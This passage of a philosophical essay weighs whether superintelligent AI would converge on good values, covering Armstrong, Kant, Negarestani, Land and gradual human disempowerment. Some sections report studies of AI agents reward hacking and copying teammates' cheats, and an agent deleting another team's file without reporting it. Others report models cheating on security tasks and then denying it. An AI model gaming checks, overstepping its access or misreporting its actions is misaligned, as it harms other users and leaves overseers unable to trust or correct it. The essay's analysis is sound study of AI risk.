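One possibility is that it answers to moral facts. Armstrong posted an earlier version of his paper online, *General purpose intelligence*, with a note that it was aimed at the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". The Oxford University Press blog post *What might superintelligences value?* connects this instinct with Immanuel Kant. According to the post, Kantians believe that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so rational beings' desires will converge as they learn more, while followers of Hume think knowledge can show people how to satisfy their desires but shouldn't change those desires. A reader objected that Kant's moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, perfectly rational Kantians could go on wanting different things.

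Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely because people with other goals would try to prevent it. If a dictator wanted a superintelligence that served the dictatorship and suspected that it would develop a conscience, the designers would do everything they could to stop that. For convergence to hold, all such attempts would have to fail, even when the designers knew exactly what they were trying to avoid.

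Armstrong also compares two ways of stating the idea. "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, while "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. This shows how much the wording matters, but "algorithm" has connotations too, since it suggests something like a chess program. Armstrong quotes a commentator who asked how good such a program would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. A Kantian can agree that no amount of chess skill would be enough, because the Kantian claim is about agents that can ask whether to play chess at all.

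If convergence applies only to agents that can ask such questions, as that reply implies, it offers no protection from other powerful systems. The Oxford University Press post makes this point about "myopic" machines, which might be superefficient at manipulating their surroundings without any rational sophistication.

Even if all rational agents converged on the same values, those values might not favour people. The post imagines superintelligences that understand the universe far better than people do and discover a God or cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set people aside. Müller and Cannon doubt the argument for AI risk, but they think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best solution, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept that view. They don't advocate extinction, and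 they add that it might not involve harming anyone.

The capacity to revise its ends can make a system more dangerous if those ends start out good. Suppose a machine that cares about people revises its ends a hundred times, and each revision has a 1% chance of permanently removing that concern. The chance that the concern survives all hundred revisions is about 37%. Someone who believes that reason supports concern for people will reject the 1% figure, but that belief needs an argument beyond the fact that the machine can revise its ends.

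### Whether people would keep it honest

Brandom's theory suggests that a system might instead have to justify revisions of its aims to other participants. A system that gives reasons has to give them to somebody, and if it argued with people, it would face their objections. But the other participants don't have to be people. In Negarestani's own thought experiment, as Le describes it, the automaton Kanzi learns to reason by talking to two automata that are already sapient. A community of machines could correct one another's aims at length without consulting humans.

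Human agreement wouldn't guarantee decent aims either. Armstrong mentions that many people used to enjoy public torture and executions, and a machine that had to satisfy them would have learned to value these too. People also need a way to get their objections acted on. The nurse who criticised the hospital's waiting-list target could change it only if the manager listened or had to answer to someone who did.

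*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, which give some idea of how present AI agents influence one another. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

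The habit also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results show that seeing one another's work can spread bad conduct among agents instead of correcting it, even when the work is labeled "rejected." The label gives no reason, so the results don't show how agents would respond to a good reason for not cheating. Anyone who expects a community of AI agents to improve its members' aims has to explain why discussion would work differently.

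### How often AI agents break the rules

Other tests measure how often agents cheat without a bad example to follow. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

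The table shows seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the ranking may not mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that uncertainty to explain. All of these models can discuss at length why someone shouldn't delete a colleague's files, so being able to give the reason evidently doesn't determine how often an agent acts on it. The low scores also show that developers can make cheating rare, at least on these tasks, even though no one has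 settled whether the models are sapient.

According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute defined cheating as any action that was outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited. When it questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit that they had cheated, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

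A follower of Brandom could treat this as evidence that the models aren't really participants. But people who cheat also deny it and make excuses, and they remain answerable for what they did. For safety, the more important result is that asking a system to explain its actions doesn't reliably reveal what it did.

### Nick Land's argument against orthogonality

Nick Land, the philosopher who influenced Negarestani's first book, also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't expect the outcome to be good for people. He expects technological capitalism to produce a superintelligence beyond human comprehension. Le quotes his remark that it is "utterly superstitious" to imagine that human dominion on Earth will last for centuries more.

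Bostrom and Omohundro think an AI would seek resources and improve itself as a means to some other goal. According to Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land's essay "Against Orthogonality" appeals to the idea that such drives will motivate any intelligence. Land sees these drives as more than means to a higher end. He gives a special place to the "will to think", a drive to examine and improve oneself, including one's values. On this view, a system that refused to examine its values would be deliberately stupid and would probably lose a fight with one that had no such restriction, so a paperclip maximizer is unlikely to last.

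This argument is about which systems would survive competition, while Bostrom's thesis is about which systems are possible, so both could be right. Caring about paperclips also probably wouldn't be much of a handicap. Suppose a system that puts everything into its own growth expands by 10% a year, and a rival that diverts a little to paperclips expands by 9.9%. After a century, the first system is only about 10% larger. A patient paperclip maximizer could avoid even this disadvantage by making no paperclips until it had won.

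Land could reply that the maximizer's real handicap is in its thinking, because it has to avoid any line of thought that might change its goal. But as Häggström argued, it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it can think freely. Land needs to show that such an agent would eventually adopt a different standard, and an appeal to competition doesn't show this.

Negarestani and Land agree that a highly developed intelligence would outgrow making paperclips, but they disagree about how. Negarestani thinks it would do so by giving and asking for reasons in a public language. Land thinks machines can do much of what philosophers reserve for reasoners. Le reports Land's example of Bitcoin, whose shared ledger records every transaction and automatically excludes counterfeit copies of a coin, so no judge has to decide which one is genuine. But the ledger settles only a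 question that its designers had already made precise: it can establish that a coin changed hands, but not whether the payment was extortion.

Le concludes that Land can answer all of Negarestani's objections. Negarestani's response, *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), treats the confrontation as a decision about what counts as philosophy. That may be a fair answer to a philosopher, but it doesn't help predict what a self-improving machine would do, since a machine could disregard human purposes without holding any philosophical position.

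For someone who wants people to survive, Negarestani's picture isn't much more comforting than Land's. He thinks artificial general intelligence should be modelled on the human, but by "the human" he means the capacities that make a mind possible, chiefly language and life with other reasoners. A civilisation of machines that argued with one another would have those capacities even if no people were left. Negarestani could reply that reasoners shouldn't destroy those they reason with. Many people would agree, but this is a moral norm, and Brandom's rules about what a speaker is committed and entitled to say don't include it.

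### How people could lose control gradually

These arguments all concern what a powerful AI system would want or be able to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require any AI to seize power. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also depend on people's work, which limits how badly people can be neglected. If machines did the work, this dependence would disappear, and people's deliberate control would weaken with it.

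In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. If AI systems could do that work better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that machines might soon take, which would speed up the shift to AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity could be misleading.

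States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. If a government gets $90 of every $100 in revenue from wages, a strike that halves wages costs it $45. If $95 came from AI companies' profits and $5 from wages, the same strike would cost it $2.50, as long as the machines kept running. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to respond to their citizens. Human soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and a government with an automated security force wouldn't have to worry about that.

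Culture has depended on people too, so an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could persist without human followers.

These systems might not keep each other in check. A government could address the economic problem by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on them, which would put more strain on democracy. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

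Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because machines could make more profitable use of them. Neither result requires a malicious AI. The drift could continue even if every system followed its specification exactly.

This mechanism requires only that machines compete successfully with people for work, so it doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. It would operate with reasoners as well as mere optimizers, because a sapient machine that ran a company and gave up profit for people's sake could lose its customers to a less scrupulous rival, as a human manager could. The market that creates this pressure isn't generally intelligent on the normative definition, and it wasn't before AI either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring the process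 through figures such as labour's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Economists could collect these without deciding whether any of the systems was intelligent.

The abilities that Negarestani values could make some difference to AI risk, even though the definition itself doesn't. A machine able to question its orders might refuse to fire on a crowd. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments find AI attractive partly because machines, if successfully controlled, don't challenge authority out of personal conviction. Buyers who want obedience would choose systems that can't question the goals they are given, so competition might favour optimizers over reasoners.

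Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that worsens the process, but not feedback that slows it. In reality, people would notice what was happening, argue about it and organise, and the resulting conflict could stop or redirect the trend. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major upheavals before such AI arrives.

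This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect it to become less effective as states and employers need people less. Each view could be right about a different stage. A strike can still do great damage while a government gets most of its revenue from taxing wages, so the outcome may depend on whether people act before that changes.
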